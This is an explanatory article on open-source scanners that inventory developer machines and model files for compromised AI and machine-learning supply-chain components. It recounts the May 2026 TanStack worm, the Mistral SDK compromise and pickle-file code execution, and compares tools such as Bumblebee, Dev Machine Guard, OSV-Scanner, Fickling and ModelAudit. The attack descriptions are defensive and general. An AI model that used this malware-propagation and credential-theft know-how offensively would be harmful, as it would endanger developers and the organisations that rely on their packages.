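# Open-source security scanners for AI and machine learning software supply chains

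## What an AI supply chain contains and how it is attacked

An AI supply chain is everything made by others that goes into building or running an AI system: software packages, model files, datasets, editor extensions, the tools that AI agents call, and the services that build and publish software. Open-source security scanners, whose code anyone can read, check these parts for known flaws and signs of tampering. Many are read-only, meaning they inspect files already on disk without running, installing or changing them. They work this way because some of the things they inspect can do damage as soon as a person installs or opens them.

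### Four downloads on one laptop

A developer building a customer-service assistant might start by installing a package, a bundle of reusable code, from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Suppose the package is a model company's library that lets other people's programs call its models. The company wrote that library, but the library depends on other packages, which depend on more, and the developer has probably never heard of most of the people who maintain them. Her package manager, the program that downloads these packages, chooses an exact version of each and records the list in a lockfile, so that a colleague who installs the project later gets the same set.

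Some package code runs during installation, in install scripts that the package manager runs automatically, often for routine tasks such as compiling a component for the developer's machine. The rest runs when a program imports the package. In both cases, the code normally has the developer's permissions and can read the same files and credentials, including cloud keys in the home directory, SSH keys for servers, and tokens for changing code on GitHub or publishing the developer's packages. npm changed how it handles install scripts in July 2026. From version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has allowed them, and it lists the packages whose scripts it skipped at the end of installation. On his blog, Stéphane Robert calls this the first break with the old behaviour in sixteen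 years.

Next she downloads a model. It may come from a large laboratory, or from someone she doesn't know who modified the laboratory's model and uploaded the result. A model file should contain little more than numbers, but the older pickle format, which Python uses to save objects, can run code when a program loads the file. That code has access to the same credentials as a package would, perhaps on a server that also holds the training data. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptive data, so loading it runs no code.

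Then she adds an extension to her code editor. It may have been made by a software company or by one person in their spare time, and it can run whenever the editor is open, on the same computer as her source code and keys. SiliconANGLE's *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026) describes a breach that gave attackers around 4,000 of GitHub's internal code repositories. The outlet had earlier reported that an employee installed a poisoned extension for the editor VS Code.

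Last, she connects an AI agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. Often, the agent's application starts the server on her laptop when she opens the application. A server that reads her company's database needs the database password, which often ends up in the MCP configuration file. The documentation in Phantom's *bumblebee*, a copy of Perplexity's inventory scanner Bumblebee, mentions that these files can contain credentials. Wake, in *Investigating AI Tools and Modern Linux Intrusions*, reports that in April 2026 researchers at OX Security described a weakness in the launching mechanism that let attackers run commands of their choice and affected more than 7,000 reachable servers. The vendor called the behaviour expected, so Wake tells responders to assume it will persist. She may also load agent skills, which are packages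 of instructions, sometimes with scripts that run when the agent uses them.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

A component can be dangerous by accident or by intent. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Tanstack/Start-Server-Core package* has one entry describing malware and another describing a bug in how the same package unpacks incoming requests. Because of the bug, a specially written request could trigger a different function on the server from the one it was sent to.

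A vulnerability is a bug that does no harm until an attacker finds an application that uses the package and sends a request that triggers it. The application's owner therefore usually has some time to upgrade, which removes the problem. A scanner finds the vulnerability by comparing the installed version with the range of versions known to have the flaw. Malicious code runs when the package is installed or imported, and upgrading afterwards does not undo the theft of a key. Once a malicious release has been identified, a scanner can look for that exact version. Before then, it has to look for suspicious features in the code, such as a new install script or a large block of deliberately unreadable text. A scanner that looks for such features will miss most accidental bugs, because they look like ordinary code.

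Advisories, which are notices that name a component and its affected versions, cover both vulnerabilities and malware, but their labels don't always separate the two. OSV, an open database of advisories, keeps a separate series of records for malware, including *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), which is summarized as "Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)". But OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which covers malware in 42 packages, also has a CVE number and a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, both of which are normally used for vulnerabilities. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) calls the company's hijacked release the "vulnerable version". Someone who read only that phrase might just upgrade and miss the advisory's instruction to replace every secret on the machine.

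### The campaign of 11 May 2026

Those last three advisories all concern one attack. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, and a good deal of otherwise unrelated software depends on its code. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, reconstructs how an outsider managed to publish under the project's name.

That morning the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's public code, which anyone can do. An automated job meant to measure the size of the build ran the proposed code with access to a cache that the project's release process also used. By 11:29 UTC the cache held altered files. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, leaving almost no visible trace. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release process and restored the altered files. The attacker's code took a short-lived token that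 npm accepts as proof that a release comes from TanStack from the build machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to the registry.

Nobody had stolen an npm password or token. The releases carried valid provenance, a cryptographic certificate recording which project's build process made a package. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid provenance. The certificates were accurate, because TanStack's build process had produced the releases, but they do not cover whether the code is safe. TanStack also admits to some luck, because the attacker's code broke the project's tests and made the intrusion easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

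When a developer installed one of these versions, npm fetched an extra component and ran its script, which started a 2.3-megabyte program hidden in the package. According to OSV, the program collected SSH keys and credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub, npm, and two systems that companies use to run servers and store secrets. It sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. The extra component was designed to fail after that, and because npm treats it as optional, npm discarded it and left no trace of it in the folder of installed packages. npm 12 no longer fetches such components from code repositories or runs their scripts unless the developer allows it.

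The program was also a worm that looked up which other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside. Snyk found that it wrote copies of itself into the project settings of VS Code and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so uninstalling the package did not remove every copy. It could also install a small monitor that deleted the user's home directory if the stolen GitHub token stopped working. Snyk therefore instructs victims to disable the monitor before revoking the token.

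Mistral AI traced its involvement to one developer's device. The worm published three versions each of three Mistral packages on npm, but these did not work because the loader looked for a file that was not there. The PyPI release, version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, did work. Its malicious code ran only on Linux, when a program imported the package, and began collecting credentials in the background. npm's new defaults do not affect code that runs on import, and SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) points out that a sandbox that monitors only installation would miss it too.

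The malicious versions stayed available for hours, although an outside researcher posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first publication. TanStack could mark the versions as deprecated, which warns people without blocking installation, but npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing most of them because other packages depended on them. It had to wait for npm to remove those, which by TanStack's account added hours during which people could still install them. The Mistral packages on npm stayed available from 22:45 until 01:53, according to the advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026), and the PyPI release for about three hours.

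A few hours was enough for the worm to reach Grafana Labs and OpenAI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had malicious code running on its build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one. An attacker used it to copy all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay. At OpenAI, the worm reached two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify an application as OpenAI's, so the company replaced the certificates and asked every Mac user to update. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says it was already rolling out settings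 that refuse very new package releases, but the two devices did not have them yet. A one-day waiting period would have kept out the Mistral releases, which npm and PyPI removed after about three hours.

### What the totals count

Accounts of the campaign give totals from 42 to more than 170, mostly because they count different things. A package is a name on a registry, and a version is one release under that name. Some accounts call a version an artifact. TanStack's 84 artifacts are two versions of each of 42 packages. The larger figures cover everyone the worm reached, not only TanStack.

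| Account | Scope | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | TanStack's own packages | 42 | 84 |
| Snyk | the whole wave | 169 | 373 |
| SafeDep | the whole wave, npm and PyPI | over 170 on npm, 2 on PyPI | 404 |

The totals in the last two rows probably differ because they were counted at different times and by different methods. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, cautioned a day after the attack that the totals depended on the tracker and were still changing. Some of the confusion comes from reporting errors. SafeDep counts ten packages from the publisher @tallyui with three bad versions each, and one from @beproduct with eighteen. CSO Online's *Mistral AI SDK, TanStack Router hit in npm software supply chain attack* (2026) gives the version totals, 30 and 18, as package counts.

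For anyone checking machines, the affected versions matter more than the total. TanStack lists two bad releases of its `history` package, 1.161.9 and 1.161.12. As of 12 May, OSV's entry gave a version range that covered both, but its list of individual versions included only 1.161.9. A scanner that read the list and ignored the range would miss 1.161.12 on a machine.

### Which machines hold it now

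When an advisory names a package version, a company's administrator needs to find which computers currently have it. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM, a project that connects programs to many companies' models, tells users to check whether `mistralai` 2.4.6 is installed and remove it if so. This takes a minute in one Python environment, but a company may have hundreds of laptops with a dozen projects on each. Mistral AI's list of places to check includes lockfiles, build artifacts, package caches, private mirrors of the registry, and container images (packaged copies of a working environment). Microsoft gives similar advice about a later wave of the worm, which hit more than 400 packages.

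Many companies already keep a bill of materials, a structured list of the components in a piece of software. It is the obvious place to start, but it covers only what went into the product. It can miss some of the affected TanStack packages, such as plugins that check code for errors and panels that help with debugging, because developers use these while they work and usually leave them out of what they ship. It also leaves out the editor extensions and MCP servers on a developer's laptop, and a dependency that somebody tried on the evening of 11 May and abandoned before the next release.

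Endpoint monitoring, which records the processes that run on a machine and the connections they make, had a fair chance of detecting the TanStack program while it ran. It is less effective against code that has not run yet. A Mac could hold the malicious `mistralai` release for months without starting a suspicious process, until someone copied the environment's packages to a Linux server. Malware can also hide from the monitor. In June 2026 attackers poisoned more than 1,500 packages in a community repository for Arch Linux, and where their program gained full control of a machine, it hid its activity at the kernel level. Wake warns that the standard commands for listing processes and files can't be trusted on such a machine, and a file scanner may be unreliable there too.

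The remaining evidence is in the lockfiles, package folders, extension manifests and agent configurations on each disk. Reading these files answers the responder's question most directly, but a match only shows that the version is present, not that its code ran. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because a developer who installed a bad TanStack release at 7:30 that evening and switched to a clean one the next morning could have had her keys stolen and still have a clean lockfile.

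## Scanners that take inventory of developer machines

A read-only scanner must not run anything it inspects, so it can't use the package manager to look for a package. Commands such as `npm ls`, which lists a JavaScript project's packages, and `pip show`, which looks up an installed Python package by name, start a program on a machine that may already be compromised.

Pip runs on Python, which processes startup files in its package folder every time it starts, and those files can contain code. If a malicious package has left one there, a responder who uses pip to look up the package runs the attacker's code again. The package manager Yarn can run a copy of itself stored inside the project, so a responder who runs Yarn in a tampered project may start a program the attacker chose.

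Installing a project to see everything it depends on is riskier still. Bucaro's *Auditing Developer Machines for Supply Chain Exposure with Bumblebee* describes a March 2026 attack on axios, a popular library for sending web requests. Two releases, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, pulled in a dependency whose install script ran a program that let the attacker control the machine remotely. Suppose a developer had copied a colleague's project whose lockfile named 1.14.1 but had not installed it. Her laptop would have held the version number but none of the malicious code. A responder who installed the project to check it could have infected the laptop if the company's private mirror still had the release. npm 12 would have skipped the script by default, but she might have had an older version. Installation also rewrites the package folder, which the responder may need as evidence.

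### How Bumblebee works

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released Bumblebee in May 2026. It is a single program for macOS and Linux that lists the software components on a computer and can compare them with an exposure catalogue, a machine-readable list of components known to be compromised. It stops after each scan, so a company that wants regular scans has to schedule them with its own software.

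The user chooses one of three profiles, which determine where the scanner looks. The baseline profile covers the usual locations of a developer's tools, including globally installed packages, editor and browser extensions, and MCP configurations, but not projects. The project profile covers development folders. The deep profile covers any folder the user names, including a whole home directory, which the other two profiles do not allow. Bucaro suggests running baseline scans every fifteen minutes or at login, project scans daily, and deep scans when an advisory comes out.

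A scan of the wrong folders can look the same as a scan that found nothing. By default, Bumblebee's project profile searches five folders: `code`, `src`, `Developer`, `Projects` and `workspace`. Bucaro keeps his projects in `dev`, so a company that ran the default project scan on his laptop would have missed all of them. He used a deep scan instead. Bumblebee has a quick command that prints the folders it would search, which is worth running on a few laptops before a company relies on the defaults.

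Within the chosen folders, Bumblebee skips those that usually hold credentials, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`, and picks out files by name. The README in Phantom's copy of the project lists what it reads:

| Component | Files |
|---|---|
| npm packages | `package-lock.json`, `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, and package metadata in `node_modules` |
| pnpm, Yarn and Bun packages | `pnpm-lock.yaml` and pnpm's package folder, `yarn.lock`, `bun.lock` |
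| Python packages | metadata that installation leaves behind, such as `METADATA` and `PKG-INFO` |
| Go modules | `go.sum`, `go.mod` |
| Ruby packages | `Gemfile.lock`, installed `.gemspec` files |
| PHP packages | `composer.lock`, `installed.json` |
| Homebrew software | installation receipts and markers |
| Editor extensions | manifests for VS Code, Cursor, Windsurf and VSCodium |
| Browser extensions | manifests for Chromium-type browsers and Firefox |
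| MCP servers | JSON configurations, including those of Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cline and Gemini CLI |
| Agent skills | lockfiles written by the skills.sh installer |

The Python row has no lockfiles, so a Python match comes from the traces of an installation, whereas an npm match may come from a lockfile alone. If a project's requirements include `mistralai` 2.4.6, the malicious release from May, Bumblebee won't report it until somebody installs it. *Perplexity Bumblebee* (2026), an article from Corti.com, points out that a developer's machine can hold many versions of a Go module fetched over time, so a match may concern a version that no current project uses.

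Bumblebee records each component with a standard set of fields, including its ecosystem, name, version, the file it came from, and the computer and user. It puts packages from npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun in a single ecosystem, `npm`, so one catalogue entry covers all four. Each record also has a normalised name, because a package's name can be spelled in more than one way. PyPI, for instance, treats `My_Package` and `my-package` as the same package.

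Each record also has a confidence level. High means the exact name and version came from a package manager's or extension's own metadata. Medium means the name is reliable but the version or source is incomplete. Low means Bumblebee found only a reference, such as a line in a configuration file, which doesn't prove that anyone installed that version. The level describes how well Bumblebee identified the component, so a finding can have high confidence even if nobody has run the package.

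If the responder supplies a catalogue, Bumblebee compares the records with its entries. The rule is equality on three fields:

*match = same ecosystem, and same name, and a version that the entry lists*

Bumblebee doesn't check which of two versions is later, and it reports a match only when every field matches exactly. Cankurt's *Bumblebee* (2026) describes one exception, an asterisk in place of the version number, which matches every version of a package. This would be useful for a package that was malicious from its first release.

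The last record summarizes the run. It lists the folders searched, the number of files considered, the number of findings, and a status of complete, partial or error. A run is partial if it reached its time limit or someone interrupted it, so a partial run with no findings gives little information about the files Bumblebee didn't reach. A company that collects results centrally can't assume a laptop is clean if its summary is missing.

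Even a complete run can have gaps. In Bucaro's run, Bumblebee lacked permission to open one folder and could not extract any servers from one MCP configuration. He considered both gaps harmless, and they probably were, but on another laptop an unreadable folder might contain the bad package. Bumblebee sends warnings about these gaps to a separate output stream and includes only the number of warnings in the summary.

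Bumblebee's warnings are easy to lose. The *Complete Guide to Security Scanning on Developer Machines* (2026), from the Japanese technology company Classmethod, offers a script that makes Bumblebee's output easier to read, but the example command discards the warnings. The script prints "STATUS: CLEAN" in green whenever there are no findings. The example command also doesn't supply a catalogue, so the clean result on about 7,000 components came from a scan that didn't check them against any catalogue.

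### Passwords in agent configurations

Bumblebee has to open MCP configurations to learn which servers they list. Any passwords there are usually in each server's block of environment values, which Bumblebee leaves out of its records, according to the README in Phantom's copy.

That assurance covers the environment block, but some people put a key in the server's web address or in the command that starts it, so a company should look at a few real records before collecting them from every laptop. Error messages can also leak secrets. StepSecurity's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix that stops Dev Machine Guard, the company's own inventory tool, from including the contents of unreadable configuration files in its error messages.

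The rest of the inventory can be sensitive too. Bumblebee can send its records to a company server, and *Perplexity Bumblebee* warns that the file paths in them can reveal usernames, customers' names and internal projects. An option to send only findings greatly reduces what leaves the laptop, but without the inventory, the company will have no earlier records to search when the next advisory comes out.

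### Who writes the catalogue

Bumblebee's repository includes a folder of catalogues covering recent attacks, which Perplexity assembles from public reports with its AI agent, Perplexity Computer. According to *Perplexity Bumblebee Shakes Loose Hidden Threats on Dev Desktops*, a DevOps.com article, each threat becomes a pull request (a proposed change to the repository) that links to the sources and gives the ecosystem, name and version of the compromised software, and a person reviews it and decides whether it belongs in the catalogue. Classmethod wrote in June 2026 that the only practical catalogue was internal to Perplexity, but Bucaro had already used the public ones in May.

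It makes sense to have an AI model write the first draft, because the work is mostly copying and an attack like the one in May can involve several hundred versions. If the model adds a version that was never compromised, Bumblebee raises a false alarm and somebody investigates. Omitting a compromised version is harder to catch, because Bumblebee then reports nothing that would prompt anyone to look.

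A reviewer who checks every line of the draft against its source will catch the false alarm but not the omission. To catch the omission, the reviewer also has to check that everything in the source reached the draft. Even then, the reviewer can miss something if the source is incomplete, as OSV's list of versions for TanStack's `history` package was. Comparing that list with TanStack's own would have shown the gap.

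Companies can also write their own entries, which need only an identifier, a title, an ecosystem, a package name, the versions and a severity. During an attack, this may be faster than waiting for Perplexity to publish one.

### One catalogue entry, three laptops

Suppose an advisory reports that someone hijacked version 1.2.3 of the npm package `example-pkg`. The security team writes a catalogue entry with the ecosystem `npm`, the package name and the version, then runs a deep scan on three laptops. Ines's laptop has a project whose lockfile lists version 1.2.3, and Tom's has one whose lockfile lists 1.2.4. Ruth has no such project, but her AI agent is configured to start `example-pkg` as an MCP server, with no version specified.

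| Laptop | Record in the full inventory | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | `npm`, version 1.2.3, high confidence | yes |
| Tom | `npm`, version 1.2.4, high confidence | no |
| Ruth | `mcp`, no version, low confidence | no |

The finding on Ines's laptop proves that her project's lockfile names the hijacked release. She may have installed that release, or she may have copied the project from GitHub and never opened it. A copy of the package in `node_modules` would show that its files had reached her disk. The finding may not mention that copy because, according to Bucaro, Bumblebee reports a package only once when it appears in both the lockfile and `node_modules`. So the team should check the folder itself.

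If the copy is there, the team still can't tell from the scan whether its code ran. For packages from npm, pnpm and Yarn, Bumblebee records whether the package has install scripts, but not whether they ran. An endpoint monitor's process logs might show whether the code ran. Without those logs, the team should assume it did and replace Ines's credentials.

Scanning Tom's laptop produces an ordinary inventory record and no finding. The result shows that his lockfile lists version 1.2.4 today, but not which version it listed yesterday or whether 1.2.4 is safe. In May, the worm published three versions of each Mistral package it hijacked on npm, so a catalogue that listed only one of them would have missed the other two.

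The team is most likely to overlook Ruth's laptop. Even if she added the version to her configuration, her record couldn't match the entry, because her record's ecosystem is `mcp` and the entry's is `npm`. The name might not match either. In Classmethod's sample output, one MCP server's name is `slack`, which is probably a label from the configuration and not a package name. If the team asked only for findings, the scan of her laptop would return only a summary.

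The configuration shows only that someone set up the agent to start this package. Ruth may never have opened the agent. But if the configuration uses a launcher such as npx, which downloads packages on demand, her laptop may have downloaded version 1.2.3 while it was the newest release. To find her laptop, the team would have to search the full inventory for the package under any ecosystem or version, then look for a downloaded copy in the launcher's cache.

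### Dev Machine Guard

StepSecurity, a company that sells tools for protecting software development, released a similar scanner two months before Bumblebee. In *Dev Machine Guard Is Now Open Source*, Kurmi (2026) explains that the company had helped detect earlier npm attacks, but its customers still had to find out which laptops had the bad packages. Security teams were passing hastily written scripts around on Slack, with no way to check what the scripts had covered.

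The first public version of Dev Machine Guard was a shell script for macOS, partly so that security teams could read every line before running it. It listed editors, extensions, AI agents, MCP configurations and, optionally, JavaScript packages. StepSecurity's *Dev Machine Guard* describes the current tool as a compiled program that also runs on Windows and Linux. Anyone can run it locally for free. Paying customers send the results to StepSecurity and search them in a dashboard.

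StepSecurity's scanner covers more than Bumblebee does. The March version already read the MCP settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Bumblebee's first releases did not. Later updates added Rust and .NET packages, and version 1.19.1, from November 2026, added packages for Java, Swift and Conda (a system for managing Python environments). By then StepSecurity was also reporting malicious files, which it identifies with detection rules. Customers can dismiss a result as a false positive or as a file used in tests, which is rarely necessary when a scanner looks for an exact name and version.

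The dashboard also keeps a history. StepSecurity's *OSS Packages* describes a page that shows when the tool first and last detected each package, and a search by date range. If a laptop had version 1.2.3 of a package during Monday's scan and 1.2.4 during Tuesday's, a team could still find the earlier version. Bumblebee keeps nothing between runs, but a company can get much the same result by saving every full inventory and searching the old ones when an advisory comes out. Neither method detects a package that was installed and removed between two scans.

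It is less clear whether Dev Machine Guard is strictly read-only. StepSecurity states that for eight package ecosystems, including Go, Rust and Java, the tool only reads files and does not run package managers or project code. It does not say this on the same page about JavaScript, Python and Homebrew. The source code is public, so a team can check it before running the tool on a suspect machine.

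### Ranges of vulnerable versions

OSV-Scanner, a free tool from Google, reads lockfiles and looks up the packages in OSV. It is mainly for finding accidental flaws, and these need a different matching rule. A flaw usually stays in a package from the release that introduced it until somebody fixes it, so an advisory can describe the affected versions as a range:

*match = introduced ≤ installed version < fixed*

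If `example-pkg` had a bug that was introduced in 1.0.0 and fixed in 1.2.4, the range would include Ines's 1.2.3 but not Tom's 1.2.4. It would also include 1.1.7 on a fourth laptop, although nobody had listed that version. A scanner that uses ranges has to follow each ecosystem's rules for ordering releases. For example, version 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0, although it comes first alphabetically.

Version ranges work less well for hijacked releases. A range that covered both bad versions of TanStack's `history` package, 1.161.9 and 1.161.12, would also include any clean releases in between. A list of exact versions avoids this, but it must be complete to catch every bad release.

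OSV-Scanner and Bumblebee overlap because OSV also covers malware, but Bumblebee gives a responder less to read. When Classmethod ran OSV-Scanner on a folder of development projects, it reported 908 vulnerabilities, 30 of them critical. To decide which to fix first, Classmethod wrote a script that added two public sources: a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. That approach is sensible for planning a month of upgrades. Bumblebee's output is more useful to someone urgently looking for one hijacked release. For Bucaro's laptop, it was a single summary record with no findings.

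### Exposed secrets

When a team learns that malicious code reached a laptop, it needs to find out what the code could have stolen. TruffleHog searches files for passwords, access tokens and keys by matching known patterns and looking for strings that seem unusually random. It can then check with the service that issued a key whether the key still works. When Classmethod ran TruffleHog on a folder of Claude Code's files, it searched 552 megabytes in 14.4 seconds and found no secrets.

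The check makes the results much more useful, since a disk may contain dozens of expired or made-up keys. But TruffleHog uses each key it tests, so a responder may want to run the search without the check first, especially if the company is watching a stolen key for signs of the attacker and doesn't want its own tests in the logs.

Classmethod recommends showing only the keys that pass TruffleHog's check, to reduce noise. That seems reasonable for everyday use, but after a theft it could hide a real password for an internal database that TruffleHog couldn't reach. A later scan of the disk also won't find a key that the developer deleted after the malware copied it. TruffleHog can help a team decide which keys to replace first, but its results may not include everything the attacker has.

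### Code that nobody has reported yet

Bumblebee, OSV-Scanner and Dev Machine Guard's package search can't identify a bad release that nobody has reported. GuardDog, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, might, because it checks the contents of packages against a set of rules. Datadog's *Releases* mentions rules for deliberately unreadable Python code, npm packages that send data out, links to dubious websites, and compiled programs hidden inside a package. One update added detection of Mac programs by their first few bytes, which identify the file type whatever the file is called.

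Rules like these could in principle flag a hijacked release minutes after publication, before anyone writes an advisory. They also flag legitimate packages, because many include compiled programs or compress their code until it is hard to read. Someone has to judge each result, which is manageable for one new dependency but probably not for the 6,784 package installations on Bucaro's laptop. An attacker can also test a package against public rules before releasing it.

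Bumblebee can't apply such rules because it never opens source code. If an attacker changes a package's files on a developer's disk but leaves the version number alone, Bumblebee will report that version number without flagging the change.

### Gaps in coverage

According to Cankurt, the latest release of Bumblebee as of 22 July 2026 was 0.1.2. The 0.1 series does not run on Windows. According to the README for 0.1.1, it also does not read the agent configurations of Codex or of Continue, a coding assistant, because they are not in JSON. Bumblebee does not list agent skills that were simply copied into a folder, which is an easy way to share them. It detects Bun's older binary lockfiles but can't read them, and it does not support Rust, Java or .NET packages.

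Only some of these gaps are visible in the output. Bumblebee issues a warning when it finds a binary Bun lockfile, but it omits MCP servers configured in Codex without any warning. A company whose developers mostly use Codex could scan frequently and still learn nothing about the servers its agents use. The simplest check is to add a harmless server to one laptop's configuration and see whether it appears in the inventory.

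A catalogue also goes out of date, and the scan result doesn't show its age. A scan that uses last month's copy will finish with the status "complete" and no findings, even if the laptop has a package that attackers hijacked this morning. So a company that distributes the catalogue to its laptops should record which version each laptop used.

The only published speed figure for Bumblebee seems to come from Bucaro, whose deep scan on 27 May 2026 considered 150,020 files in 482 milliseconds. Bumblebee opens only files whose names it recognises, so it skipped most of the 150,020. This was one run on one Linux machine, and scanning a whole home directory would take longer, but the scan was fast enough that speed is unlikely to determine how often a company scans.

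Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Bumblebee's accuracy. Its built-in self-test looks for two fake packages in files stored inside the program. This shows that a copy of Bumblebee works, but not how well it handles the mixture of files on real laptops. *Perplexity Bumblebee* suggests trying a small catalogue of fake package names before a wider rollout. A company could also plant a harmless package on a few laptops, once for each package manager and agent its developers use, and count how many copies the scan finds.

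## Scanners for model files

Bumblebee does not list model files. People often download models directly, without a package manager to record them, and a model's name is weak evidence of what the file contains because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. Scanners for models therefore open the file and look for code.

### Pickle files are programs

Python's pickle format saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for sharing models, uses the simplest case, a line of text, as its example in *Pickle Scanning*. The saved file has five instructions, which give the format version, give the length of what follows, supply the text, keep a reference to it, and stop.

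Python can rebuild text without any extra code. A calendar date needs some, because dates belong to a class in Python's standard library. A pickle of the date 11 May 2026 contains these instructions, apart from a few for bookkeeping:

| Instruction | Effect when Python loads the file |
|---|---|
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'datetime'` | puts the word "datetime" on the stack |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'date'` | puts the word "date" on top of it |
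| `STACK_GLOBAL` | takes both words and imports the class they name, `datetime.date` |
| `SHORT_BINBYTES` | adds four bytes that encode the year, month and day |
| `TUPLE1` | wraps those bytes as an argument |
| `REDUCE` | calls `datetime.date` with the argument, which creates the date |
| `STOP` | returns the finished date to the program |

The stack is a pile of values, and each instruction adds to the top or takes from it. Model files use the same instructions on a larger scale. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The pickle names the library's function for reading weights, and loading the pickle calls that function.

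The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. A pickle can't contain a new function, but it can name a built-in Python function that runs text as code and supply the text, which then runs during loading.

A scanner can read the instructions without executing them. Python's `pickletools` module prints them as a list, so a scan of the file above would show `STACK_GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` without creating a date. The scanner then works out which function each import refers to and decides whether that function is acceptable. It may have to unpack the file before reading the instructions, because PyTorch, the most common library for building models, normally stores its pickles inside a ZIP archive.

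Pickle is becoming less common, at least in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold a model's files), each with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pickle models in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams identified pickle files in slightly different ways, but most of the gap is probably due to the age of the repositories. Publishers of new models mostly choose other formats, while people still download older pickle models.

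### Forbidden and permitted functions

One way to check a pickle's imports is to compare them with a list of dangerous functions. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses on its hub, works largely this way, but Qin and colleagues class it as a hybrid because it also has a list of safe imports. Its documentation, PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of an uploaded model named `totally-harmless-model`. Picklescan reports one infected file with one dangerous import, `eval`, which runs text as code.

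ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, extends the idea to other formats, including those of the TensorFlow and Keras libraries. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads a file one byte at a time, searches for signatures of unsafe code, and ranks the severity of what it finds from low to critical. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before using it, after any further training, and before deployment, because someone could tamper with the file between these steps.

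A forbidden list has to cover every dangerous function in every Python library that might be on the developer's machine, and nobody can write such a list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains why the company's scanner, Fickling, instead uses a list of permitted imports and blocks everything else. The team examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, found that most of them used the same few imports, and put the harmless ones on the list. A permitted import must not be able to run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further imports, or start loading another pickle.

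Fickling can check a file in advance or check each import while a program loads a model. It can also translate a pickle into ordinary Python, which helps responders work out what a suspicious file was meant to do. It does this by simulating the pickle's instructions, so PyPI's *Fickling* page describes it as safe to use on malicious files. Developers can add exceptions to the list, though the safety of each exception depends on the judgement of the person who added it. Trail of Bits offers to review proposed additions.

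ModelAudit covers the most formats. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, released it as open source in March 2026. PyPI's *ModelAudit* page lists 44 scanners for model formats, archives and configuration files, and rates the formats by risk, with pickle rated high and safetensors low. ModelAudit also uses allowlists and looks for passwords and network addresses left inside model files.

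By default, ModelAudit sends usage data to its makers. The data can include sanitized model names but not the model's contents, and someone examining a suspect file may want to turn this reporting off. The tool's command for reading model metadata has a `--trust-loaders` option, which may load parts of the model and should stay off for suspect files.

Researchers have defeated rule-based scanners in published tests, so a clean result makes a malicious file less likely but doesn't rule one out.

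### Scanners under test

The makers of these tools report few errors in their tests. Trail of Bits found that Fickling caught every malicious file in its test and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* reports no false positives in a final run on 100 real models, after several rounds of fixing false alarms from earlier runs.

Independent results look very different. In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, all at eBay, built 170 pickle and PyTorch files to test three scanners. After grouping copies of the same file, they had 70 malicious cases, 65 benign ones and 10 damaged ones. They left the damaged files out of the accuracy scores.

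| Scanner | Malicious cases found (of 70) | Benign cases flagged (of 65) | Cases without a verdict (of 135) | Median time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0.96 s |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 0.06 s |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 14.3 s |

Fickling flagged every case it could assess, and ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135. Flagging every file as dangerous would have been about as accurate. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached a verdict on only half of the cases, and 48 of the remaining cases were malicious.

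The false alarms are partly due to the benign files the eBay team used. The researchers made these files artificially, and most contained custom instructions that could in principle run code but did nothing harmful. A cautious scanner flags these instructions, and the test counted this as an error because the files were harmless. Real models from popular libraries contain fewer such instructions, which is probably why the scanner makers' own figures are much better.

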